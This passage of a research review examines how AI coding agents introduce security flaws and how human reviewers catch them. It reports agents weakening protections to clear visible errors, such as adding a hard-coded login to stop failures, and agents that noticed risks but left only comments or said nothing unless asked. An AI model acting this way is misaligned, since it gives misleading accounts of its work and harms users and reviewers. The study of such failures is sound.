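Nobody has repeated these rewriting experiments with the strongest models of late 2026, but *SlopCodeBench* (2026) suggests that agents still struggle with long sequences of edits. It had agents repeatedly extend the same programs, using models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7. The structure of the code deteriorated in 77 percent of the runs, and the average number of functions with many branches grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The benchmark does not measure security, but in the GPT-4o experiment, more complex versions tended to have more vulnerabilities.

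### Copying from nearby code

Before rewriting part of a project, an agent usually reads similar code elsewhere in it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (ETH Zurich, November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested how much the security of that code matters by keeping each task identical and changing only the code nearby.

In one setting, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each built new web applications in a project that already contained other finished ones. The new application didn't depend on the existing ones, and the instructions didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every existing application, and also ran each task without any existing applications. There were 96 tasks, and a solution succeeded if it passed both functional and security tests.

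The other setting used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as additional models. The researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. Code elsewhere in the project did a similar job, and it included the relevant safety check in only one of the project's two versions. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the flaw no longer triggered it.

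| Setting | Comparison | Average difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New web application | Insecure neighbours against none | −3.4 points |
| New web application | Secure neighbours against none | +4.4 points |
| New web application | Insecure neighbours against secure ones | −7.8 points |
| Gap in a C or C++ project | Insecure similar code against secure | −35.4 points |

The 3.4-point and 35.4-point gaps come from different comparisons, so they can't be compared directly. When both settings compare insecure with secure code, the gaps are 7.8 and 35.4 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how much the agent needs the existing code. To fill in missing code in a C project, the agent must study the code around it, while a new web application can stand alone. They also chose the C and C++ tasks because similar code existed elsewhere in the project, so the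 effect would probably be smaller in an average task.

Nearby code affected GPT-5.6 Sol the most. Its success rate in the C and C++ projects was 91 percent when that code was secure and 42 percent when it was insecure. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for every model. A warning not to copy bugs and a general reminder about security each narrowed it, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure nearby code, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the bad examples. Insecure nearby code had little effect when it contained types of flaws that could not occur in the new application.

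The agents could often recognise their own mistakes when asked. When the researchers asked each agent whether a solution it had written with the known flaw had any bugs, the agents identified that flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average. Without that question, they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in its final message for 11.8 percent of its flawed solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers asked only about flawed solutions, so they didn't measure how often the same question would produce false alarms about sound code.

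When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. A model's account of its own choices may be wrong, but these answers are consistent with the experiment.

When an agent copies a flaw from nearby code, it causes a regression only if the code it is replacing had the missing protection. An unnoticed regression could also become the pattern for later changes. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility, but they studied only a single step and did not measure how flaws accumulate.

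### Causes found in vibe-coded applications

Experiments fix the task in advance, but in real projects users and agents change direction many times. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 publicly deployed web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. AI auditors searched the code, and two researchers checked each finding and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. The researchers then read the flawed code and its history to work out how each flaw arose.

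Fifty vulnerabilities were forgotten obligations, meaning that the agent had postponed a protection and never added it. In one application, the sign-in code contained a note to add password verification once the database had a field for passwords. The agent's later work gave it no reason to return to the note, so the application went online and accepted users without checking a password.

Another 110 came from incomplete propagation, in which a protection reached only some of the places that needed it. One agent wrote a check for a valid access key and applied it to a new group of functions, but left 11 older functions open. In the reverse case, an agent added a new route that bypassed a check the rest of the application already used. Only the reverse case is strictly a regression, because the 11 older functions had never had the check.

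Agents leave security work incomplete even when it is their only task. On the 353 repair tasks in *SecProbe* (2026), the best combination of model and agent program completed 28.3 percent of its runs. Average scores, which give credit for partial repairs, ranged from about 51 to 76 out of 100.

By far the largest group, with 658 vulnerabilities, involved hidden security rules, which are requirements that every safe program must meet but that users rarely state. In one case, an application inserted a response from an outside service into a web page without neutralising any code in it, so an attacker could run a program in a visitor's browser. The page looked right in ordinary use, so the user had no reason to ask for the missing step. Most of these flaws arise when the agent first writes a feature, as in the SusVibes tasks, but an agent that is unaware of a rule can also easily remove the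 code that enforces it later.

The closest match to a strict regression is a group of 100 vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues call side effects of functional fixes. In these cases, an agent removed a visible error by weakening the control that produced it. When logins kept failing in one application, for example, the agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code, so anyone who read the code could log in.

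To test whether current models still make these mistakes, the researchers picked 70 of the vulnerabilities at random, restored the code to its state before each one arose, and asked an agent to make the same change again. With a short request, GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 25.7 percent of its runs. The rate was 48.1 percent for functional fixes, but that is based on only nine cases with three runs each. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did no better overall, at 26.2 percent. Asking for code that was "ready for production" lowered the rate to 11.0 percent, while a detailed technical request raised it to 45.7 percent, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less judgement. Across all the variations, the flaw returned in 434 runs. The agent had explicitly noted the risk in 90 of these, often leaving a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing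 the problem.

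## What do public repositories show about agents' changes and their review?

Deng and colleagues knew that agents had written nearly everything in the 200 applications they examined. But most public projects contain changes by both agents and people, so researchers first have to identify which changes agents made.

### Recognising an agent's pull request

Most of these studies start from AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan published in 2025. It has since grown to 932,791 agent-written pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that identify a pull request as agent-written: an account belonging to the agent, a label from the agent's platform, or a non-human author in the record of a commit (one of the saved edits that make up a pull request).

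Security researchers mostly use a subset of AIDev that includes review comments and edited lines. It holds 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them or show they like them. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of these pull requests and Claude Code wrote 459. Half of the 33,596 come from 22 projects, and 8,913 come from one project. The pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. An average over this subset therefore mostly reflects how people used Codex in a few busy projects in 2025.

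Much AI-written code leaves no trace. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, searched for similar traces and describe their count as a minimum. They could not detect suggestions that a developer accepts inside a code editor, and the command-line version of Codex adds no mark by default. Many projects also combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the marks. Branch names, such as those starting with "codex/", are another clue, but their reliability varies. In samples that Bodkin and colleagues checked, 95 percent of the "codex/" branches had firmer evidence of an agent's involvement, compared with 42 percent of the "claude/" branches, and the rest could have come from agents or people.

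Contributors seldom disclose that they used AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop". Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9 percent of them, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6 percent. Contributors of better work may be more open, but any group of supposedly human pull requests from 2025 or 2026 probably contains some AI-written code. This makes the differences between AI and human pull requests look smaller than they are.

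Estimates of how many pull requests agents write vary for the same reasons.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | April to June 2026 | Traceable AI use in 2,135 repositories | 17.2% |
| Amplifying | Up to 27 September 2026 | Agent marks in a sample of public pull requests | 32.5% |
| GitHub | September 2026 | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft | Over 40% |

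The middle figure comes from Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a public tracker. The highest comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report, published on 28 October. GitHub counts any change that began with an agent's draft, however much a person rewrote afterwards. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share was 17 percent in March, and the number of such pull requests rose about sixfold to 110 million in September. The share grew only about 2.4 times, so the total number of pull requests must have grown about 2.5 times.

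### Security smells and scanner counts

Studies of the same dataset have given very different impressions of how risky agents' changes are. In *Trust but Verify?* (July 2026), Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala reported that 38.9 percent of 4,022 agent pull requests contained at least one security smell, a pattern that suggests a weakness without proving one. They looked only at files where mistakes are especially risky, such as build settings, cloud configurations and shell scripts. Two language models read the lines each pull request added, and a smell counted if either reported it. When the researchers compared the models with human labels on 376 file changes, 91 percent of the warnings were correct and the models had found 78 percent of the smells.

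Of the 8,701 smells, 82.3 percent were problems with supply-chain integrity, where a project can't be sure that the outside software it downloads is the software its developers chose. Usually the agent had referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of a fixed version. Whoever controls the label can later point it at different code. This is a weakness, but it causes harm only if someone tampers with the component or publishes a bad version. The sample contained only agents' pull requests, so we can't tell from the 38.9 percent whether people do any better.

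Leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys written into the code, were much rarer and more serious. Sakib and colleagues confirmed 74. Human collaborators introduced 50 of them (67.6 percent) while working on the agents' pull requests, and the agents introduced 24. Reviewers and security tools gave no warning about 60 of the 74 (81.1 percent) before the code was merged. The researchers' poster attributes the warnings about the other 14 to automated tools. It labels the 60 "silently removed", so people may have noticed some of them and deleted them without commenting.

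*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also reports that a scan flagged hard-coded credentials in 0.9 percent of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2 percent of human ones. Claude Code's rate, however, was 3.3 percent.

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied agents' pull requests to popular Python projects, keeping only those closed without any comment or discussion. They ran the static scanner Semgrep on the whole project before and after each change. The result was much more reassuring, with the number of security warnings unchanged in 98.53 percent of cases. The remaining 1.47 percent, about 70 pull requests, includes both increases and decreases.

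| | Sakib and colleagues | Hasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 4,022 that touched high-risk files | 4,762 in Python projects, closed without discussion |
| Agents | Five, in a mixed sample | Codex wrote 96% |
| Detector | Two language models | Semgrep |
| Code examined | Added lines only | Whole project, before and after |
| What counts | Any smell in the added lines | A change in the total number of warnings |
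| Result | 38.9% had a smell | 98.53% had no net change |

The two results are compatible. If an agent edits a line that already refers to a component by a movable label, and keeps the label, Sakib and colleagues' method counts a smell because a diff shows an edited line as an added one, while a before-and-after comparison finds no change. A net count can also hide a new flaw if the same pull request removes an old one. Among Cursor's accepted pull requests in Hasan and colleagues' sample, 9.8 percent introduced a warning about unlimited use of resources and 9.8 percent removed one.

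Neither method would have caught the simplified sharing function that lost its expiry check. Sakib and colleagues did not examine ordinary application code like this function. The agent caused the fault by deleting a check rather than adding code, and Semgrep would need a rule written for that particular service to detect it. So neither 38.9 percent nor 1.47 percent is an estimate of how often agents break existing protections.

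*SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real users' sessions with coding agents, using the same scanner, Semgrep. Vibe-coded commits introduced Semgrep warnings at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. This could still be consistent with Hasan and colleagues' result, because warnings can be nearly four times as common in vibe-coded commits and still be rare.

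### What happens to agents' security fixes

Agents also submit changes meant to improve security. Siddiq and colleagues searched AIDev's smaller collection for words such as "vulnerability", "password" and "token", then read all 2,598 matches by hand. About half, 1,293 pull requests, were about security, which is 3.85 percent of the collection. These pull requests try to fix or strengthen something, so they show how maintainers treat changes with a stated security purpose, which a change that weakens a protection by accident would not have.

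Among the agents' pull requests that had reached a decision, maintainers merged 61.5 percent of the security-related ones and 77.3 percent of the rest. The median time from opening to closing was 3.9 hours for security pull requests, compared with about seven minutes for the others. Security pull requests also received more comments, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.0.

Most of the gap in acceptance disappeared when Siddiq and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size, using description length as a rough measure.

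| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three quarters of the security changes, but only 29 percent of the others, are in the group with the longest descriptions, where acceptance is low for all changes. The mix of agents also matters, because Codex wrote about two thirds of the whole collection but only about a fifth of the security changes, and maintainers merged roughly 86 percent of its work whether or not it concerned security. The delay is harder to explain. Even among pull requests with long descriptions, security changes took a median of 16.5 hours, compared with 5.7 hours for others.

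People's security changes in the same projects fared better, with maintainers merging 79.2 percent of 634 pull requests, only 4.3 points less than for other human contributions. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security work, but this comparison does not adjust for size. The human security changes also took longer to close (a median of 7.0 hours) than the agents' did, so longer scrutiny of agents can't be the whole explanation.

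The reasons for rejection remain mostly unknown. Rejected security changes were larger on average, at 2,720 edited lines against 1,873 for merged ones, and had slightly longer titles. Mentioning a sensitive subject in the title made little difference. Siddiq and colleagues also trained several models to predict rejection from the title and description. The most accurate was right 71 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for always guessing "merged". Most of what decides the outcome is therefore missing from the titles and descriptions, and may include the project's habits, the reviewer's expertise or whether anyone still wants the change.

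Detectable flaws do not explain the decisions to accept or reject changes either. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep on agents' security changes. In Codex's accepted pull requests, it found 29 possible path traversals, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. It found no issues in the rejected ones. In Hasan and colleagues' sample, accepted and rejected changes had similar effects on the number of warnings.

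### How much review takes place

The broadest recent evidence on review comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who analysed public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before their methods could detect any agents. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a human other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its creation.

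In June 2026, 71.2 percent of merged pull requests with traceable AI use had such a review, compared with 78.8 percent of those without. Over the whole period, the median monthly gap was 8.1 percentage points. These figures pool all pull requests, so projects that merge the most have the most influence. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated a rate for each repository and averaged the rates, giving more weight to repositories with more core contributors. By that measure, the June figures were 78.1 percent with traceable AI use and 78.2 percent without.

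The choice of weighting can greatly change the measured review rate. Suppose a project with 10 developers merges 900 AI-written changes and reviews 60 percent of them, while a project with 90 developers merges 100 and reviews 80 percent. Pooling all the changes gives a review rate of 62 percent, which describes the typical change. Weighting the projects by their number of developers gives 78 percent, which is closer to the practice where the typical developer works. The pooled rate is more relevant to the risk for users, because every unreviewed change can contain a flaw that reaches them. But it does not show that reviewers within a given project neglect AI-written code.

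The least reviewed changes came from 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Their share of merged changes grew from 4.7 percent in early 2024 to 15.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By June, only 19.8 percent of their pull requests had a human review. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may run conventional automation rather than AI.

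Reviewers also wrote less about the code they did review. In early 2024, they left about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, this had fallen to 1.4 for changes with traceable AI use and 1.8 for the rest. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code. Comments declined in both groups, which fits a general shortage of reviewers' time better than neglect of agents' work. However, some changes in the second group were probably AI-written too.

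In Bodkin and colleagues' data, 28.8 percent of merged AI changes lacked a human review in June 2026. Guo and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, that 58.2 percent of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects were unreviewed. It comes from Li, Zhang and Hassan's 2025 study, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, so it describes an earlier generation of agents. The organisations, periods and definitions of an unreviewed change also differ.

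The 58.2 percent refers to changes without an explicit review, but someone may still have read the code. For example, a developer who starts Codex on a task may inspect the result before opening the pull request. Half of Codex's non-security pull requests in AIDev closed within about a minute, which is too fast for a careful reading after they were opened. A recorded review doesn't prove a careful reading either, since one click of approval is enough to create it.

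Review coverage of agents' changes seems to be improving. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated rates for each project before averaging them and found that the share of agents' changes without review had fallen steadily, while the human share stayed stable. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, 41 percent of their refactorings and 25 percent of their bug fixes were not reviewed. The human rates for these types of change ranged from 8 to 14 percent. The paper suggests that projects reserve their attention for the changes they consider risky. If so, refactoring is a poor choice for less review, because many of Mozilla's flaws and most of the lost cloud protections arose in reorganised code.

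Other AI models now do much of the reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as it pushed for faster development. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The decline in human review was company-wide, and AI-written changes were no less likely than others to receive one, as in the weighted figures from Bodkin and colleagues. Even when people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests, they were often steering the agent rather than independently examining its code, according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

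### Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI tools

Smells and warnings are only possible flaws. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar instead starts from confirmed vulnerabilities in public databases. For each one, it finds the commit that fixed the flaw, searches the project's history for the commit that introduced it, and checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line.

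Each step can lose cases. A commit without a trace of an agent looks human, so the method misses the same kinds of commits as AIDev. Finding the commit that introduced a flaw is also difficult. A common technique looks up which commit last changed the lines that the repair replaced. If the flaw arose because somebody deleted a check, the repair may only add lines, so there are no replaced lines to look up. This makes security regressions harder to trace than flaws in new code. Chen, Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built SecureVibeBench, and could confirm the responsible change for only about one vulnerability in twenty.

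Flaws can go unnoticed for years, as those in OpenSSH and Firefox did, so most of the vulnerabilities that agents introduced in 2026 may not appear in any database yet. A rising count could mean that agents are writing more flawed code, more code of every kind, or that tools and researchers are identifying AI involvement more often. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how much AI-written code the same projects contain.

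### Why cause is hard to establish

Agents and people do not receive the same work. In AIDev, 81.2 percent of Copilot's security changes were linked to an existing issue that described the problem, compared with 2.4 percent of Codex's. Three quarters of Devin's security changes were in web projects. A difference between two agents, or between agents and people, may therefore come from the tasks, the projects or the people supervising the work. This also applies to the ratio of 3.8 in *SWE-chat*, because someone who lets an agent write everything may be less experienced, or may be building a prototype in which security hardly matters.

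*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) uses a stronger design to study cloud configurations. It pairs agents' pull requests with human ones to compare how often they introduce smells. It also compares merge rates within the same repository, after adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month, and separates agents that disclose themselves from those that don't. This design removes many of the differences between projects, but it doesn't account for why people gave some tasks to an agent and kept others. An agent will look safer than it is if a team gives it routine edits and writes the login code by hand, and less safe if the team gives it the tedious, tangled jobs.

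## How well do human reviewers notice a security flaw?

To measure how often reviewers notice a flaw, researchers at the University of Zurich put known flaws into a change, asked developers to review it and counted how many found them. Repository data can't show this, because nobody knows how many flaws the approved changes contained.

### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked volunteers to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The results cover 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The participants knew that the study was about code review, but not that it was about security.

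Each reviewer received one of two versions of the code at random. One inserted a user's input directly into a database query, a well-known flaw called SQL injection that lets an attacker rewrite the query. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an improper benefit by entering a negative value. Both flaws were detectable from the code the reviewers saw.

After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

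| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80: 65% (54 to 75%) | 14 of 66: 21% (13 to 33%) |
| Found after the warning, by those who had missed it | 13 of 28: 46% (30 to 64%) | 7 of 52: 13% (7 to 25%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80: 19% | 45 of 66: 68% |

Almost half the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection found it after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability. They most often explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the unchecked number, and some reviewers mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. No group reviewed the code a second time without a warning, so some of the 20 discoveries made after the warning might have come simply from rereading the code.

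The researchers added the ordinary bug to check whether people took the task seriously, and only 76 of the 146 found it. In the SQL injection group, more people found the security flaw (52) than the ordinary bug (39). Reviewers therefore don't always miss security flaws more often than other bugs, and a flaw with a well-known pattern can stand out. People who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code, were more likely to find the security flaw.

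The unchecked number flaw is probably the better guide to security regressions because the code looks normal but lacks a condition, like the sharing function that lost its expiry check. A diff might make a regression easier to notice because it shows the deleted line, but both flaws in this experiment were introduced with a new feature, so reviewers had no deleted check to see.

### Asking for a security review

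Real reviewers aren't warned when a change is flawed, but a team can ask them to look for security problems in every change. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of such a request by having 150 developers review 160 lines of Java that let people register for a web service.

This time, every reviewer's code contained the same two flaws. When a database operation failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

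The researchers assigned the reviewers at random to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another received a definition of a vulnerability and a request to focus on security. The other two received the same request and a checklist. One of these groups had a general checklist of 22 questions, and the other had seven questions chosen to suit the code. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

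| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The only reviewer in the uninstructed group who noticed the logged password worked at a bank whose staff receive warnings about that mistake. Others in the group said they had focused on structure and readability, or didn't know that MD5 was weak. One said, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

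Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this result is stronger evidence than the effect of the warning in the 2021 experiment. Both support the explanation that many reviewers can recognise a flaw but aren't looking for one. However, more than half of those who received the request still missed the logged password, and those who missed the outdated method usually did so because they didn't know about the problem.

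### Eight times the odds, three times the probability

The odds of detection increased eightfold, though Braz and colleagues describe this as an increase in the probability. The odds are the number of reviewers who found the flaw divided by the number who didn't, or p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a reviewer finds it.

The calculation combines the three groups that received the security request and counts anyone who found at least one of the two flaws.

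| | Found at least one | Found neither | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to focus on security | 84 | 33 | 84/117 = 72% | 84/33 = 2.55 |
| No special instructions | 8 | 25 | 8/33 = 24% | 8/25 = 0.32 |
| Ratio | | | **3.0** | **8.0** |

The probability of detection roughly tripled from 24 percent. An eightfold rise would have taken it to 192 percent, which is impossible. Braz and colleagues' description of the 2021 experiment also confuses odds with probability. They describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found than the unchecked number. The odds ratio was 6.9 (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 14.6), but the detection rates were 65 and 21 percent, a ratio of about three. Among the reviewers who looked again after the warning, the odds ratio was 5.6 (1.9 to 16.6).

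Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is rare. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 percent doubles the probability and multiplies the odds by 2.02. When the outcome is common, the two ratios can differ greatly, as they do here.

The request to focus on security clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. The paper gives no confidence interval for the eightfold figure; the counts imply one of about 3.3 to 19, and one of about 1.6 to 5.5 for the tripled probability. The uncertainty is greatest for the logged password, which only one person in the uninstructed group found. After adjusting for reviewers' experience and other differences, the regression implies that the plain security request multiplied the odds of finding the password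 flaw by about 57, with an interval of 6 to roughly 550. For the outdated method, the odds ratio is 5.1 (1.5 to 17).

The checklists made no statistically significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Compared with the plain request, the tailored list had an odds ratio of 1.3 for finding the outdated method, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.1, so the list could have more than halved the odds or quadrupled them. Some reviewers said they had read the list only after finishing, or had ignored it. Others said they had gone back to lines they had skimmed because of it.

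Neither experiment included a version of the code without a vulnerability, so the results don't show how often reviewers who are asked to check security would raise false alarms on safe changes. That rate matters to a team that reviews many such changes.

### Three reasons for missing a flaw

Reviewers can miss a flaw because they are focused on something else, because they have become less vigilant during a long session, or because they rarely encounter flaws. These causes call for different remedies.

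A reviewer who is checking names and structure may not notice that a permission check is missing. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners what they looked for in reviews, and only nine mentioned security. Once the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it. The 2021 paper cites research on the Chromium browser project in which only about 1 percent of review comments concerned potential security flaws. Radiologists have a similar problem with incidental findings, such as a broken rib missed while looking for pneumonia (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, *How did I miss that?*, 2017). The experiment with the security request shows that a reminder can redirect attention, at least for one review.

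**Declining vigilance.** People who watch for occasional signals over a long period detect fewer of them as time passes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth described this decline in 1948, and researchers have often applied the idea to people who supervise machines. Code review differs from the classic vigilance experiments, which use brief signals, because a diff stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for medical images. A tired reviewer can reread a diff, but may not bother. Rest breaks and shorter sessions are the natural remedies, but the Zurich experiments can't show how much they would help, because each participant reviewed only one change.

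**Rare targets.** People also miss more targets when targets seldom appear, even if they are rested and know exactly what to look for. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

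People seem to search differently when the target is rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they become less willing to say a target is present, decide sooner that there isn't one, and look directly at fewer objects. In simple laboratory tasks, some misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance.

Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that when Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed specialists the same breast cancers in two settings, the specialists missed 30 percent in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent in a set where it was common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players found 92 percent of the targets that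 appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists the kinds of search in which researchers have demonstrated the effect, including baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards, but code review is not among them. The Zurich experiments did not test for the effect in code review either, because every change contained a flaw. A proper test would give two groups of reviewers the same flawed changes, mixed with a few sound changes for one group and many for the other. Without such a test, applying the 30 percent miss rate to code would be a guess. The size of the effect could be quite different for code, because reading it takes longer than scanning a picture and relies more on reasoning.

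If the effect occurs in code review, it may be hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in visual search, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. It mixed in short periods when targets were common and gave people feedback on their answers, but it also raised the number of false alarms.

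### Judging code by its author

Knowing that an AI wrote a change could make a reviewer too lenient or too strict. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Provenance bias is the tendency to judge work by its source, and it could make a reviewer reject sound code because an AI wrote it.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested provenance bias by misleading people about who wrote a patch. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. After removing people who withheld consent for research or failed attention checks, they analysed answers from 79 students and all 14 professionals.

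Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities, one at a time, with two possible patches for each. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. Participants chose the patch they considered more suitable. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice. For each participant, the researchers attributed the chosen patch to the person in two rounds and to the AI in the other two.

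| Supposed author of the chosen patch | All who switched | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32 of 186 (17.2%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| A person | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |

Switching was uncommon, so the odds ratio of 3.0 is fairly close to the probability ratio of 2.7. The significance test probably overstates the certainty somewhat, because it treats all 372 choices as independent even though each person made four. The professionals showed no difference, but 28 choices in each row are too few to rule one out. An observed rate of 2 in 28 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2 to 23 percent.

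Most participants kept the patch they had chosen whatever they heard about its author, and in more than 70 percent of their final explanations they didn't comment on the supposed author. Both patches passed the tests, and the researchers had confirmed by hand that both repaired the vulnerability. The experiment therefore measured which of two working repairs participants preferred, and switching between them could not make anyone miss a flaw.

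Before learning about the supposed authors, people mentioned security in 45 percent of their explanations and ease of understanding in 36 percent. In a questionnaire at the end, 86 percent said readability had influenced them. Iannone and colleagues examined a few explicit trade-offs and found that people preferred a secure repair to a clearer one. But a reviewer can make that choice only after noticing the difference in security, which is easy to overlook in code as tidy as the simplified sharing function.

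*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises other experiments with authorship labels, which have given mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, but the supposed author was an older kind of repair tool. In a laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study, also of 28 people, to argue that projects should label AI-written code because developers couldn't reliably recognise it.

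In the largest of these experiments, which also comes closest to measuring detection, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. They varied the stated author and the complexity of the code. The stated author had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that making a change simpler may help reviewers more than telling them who wrote it. However, the revisions were short, and the experiment was about correctness in general rather than security.

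### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9 percent initially trusted AI-written changes less.

| Answer | For a person's change | For an AI's change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would base approval mainly on thinking through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
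| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers describe sensible habits. A reviewer who thinks through critical cases would ask what happens when a share has expired, and would catch the simplified sharing function. But the survey recorded only what people said about their reviews. Respondents may have described their most careful work or the standard they think they should meet. Asking about people and AI side by side may also have encouraged them to report a difference.

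Such answers should be kept separate from measurements of how well reviewers detect flaws. In Braz and Bacchelli's survey, 111 people said they always considered security, but only nine had mentioned it unprompted. Repository data doesn't show that AI-written changes receive extra scrutiny either, since overall they are reviewed slightly less often than other changes. Reviewers who distrust AI-written code may still lack the time or knowledge to find a flaw.

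*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey by the same researchers, also of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so the respondents are probably the same people. They did not reject AI-written changes outright. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear reason and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it afterwards. A change can meet all of these conditions and still introduce a security regression.

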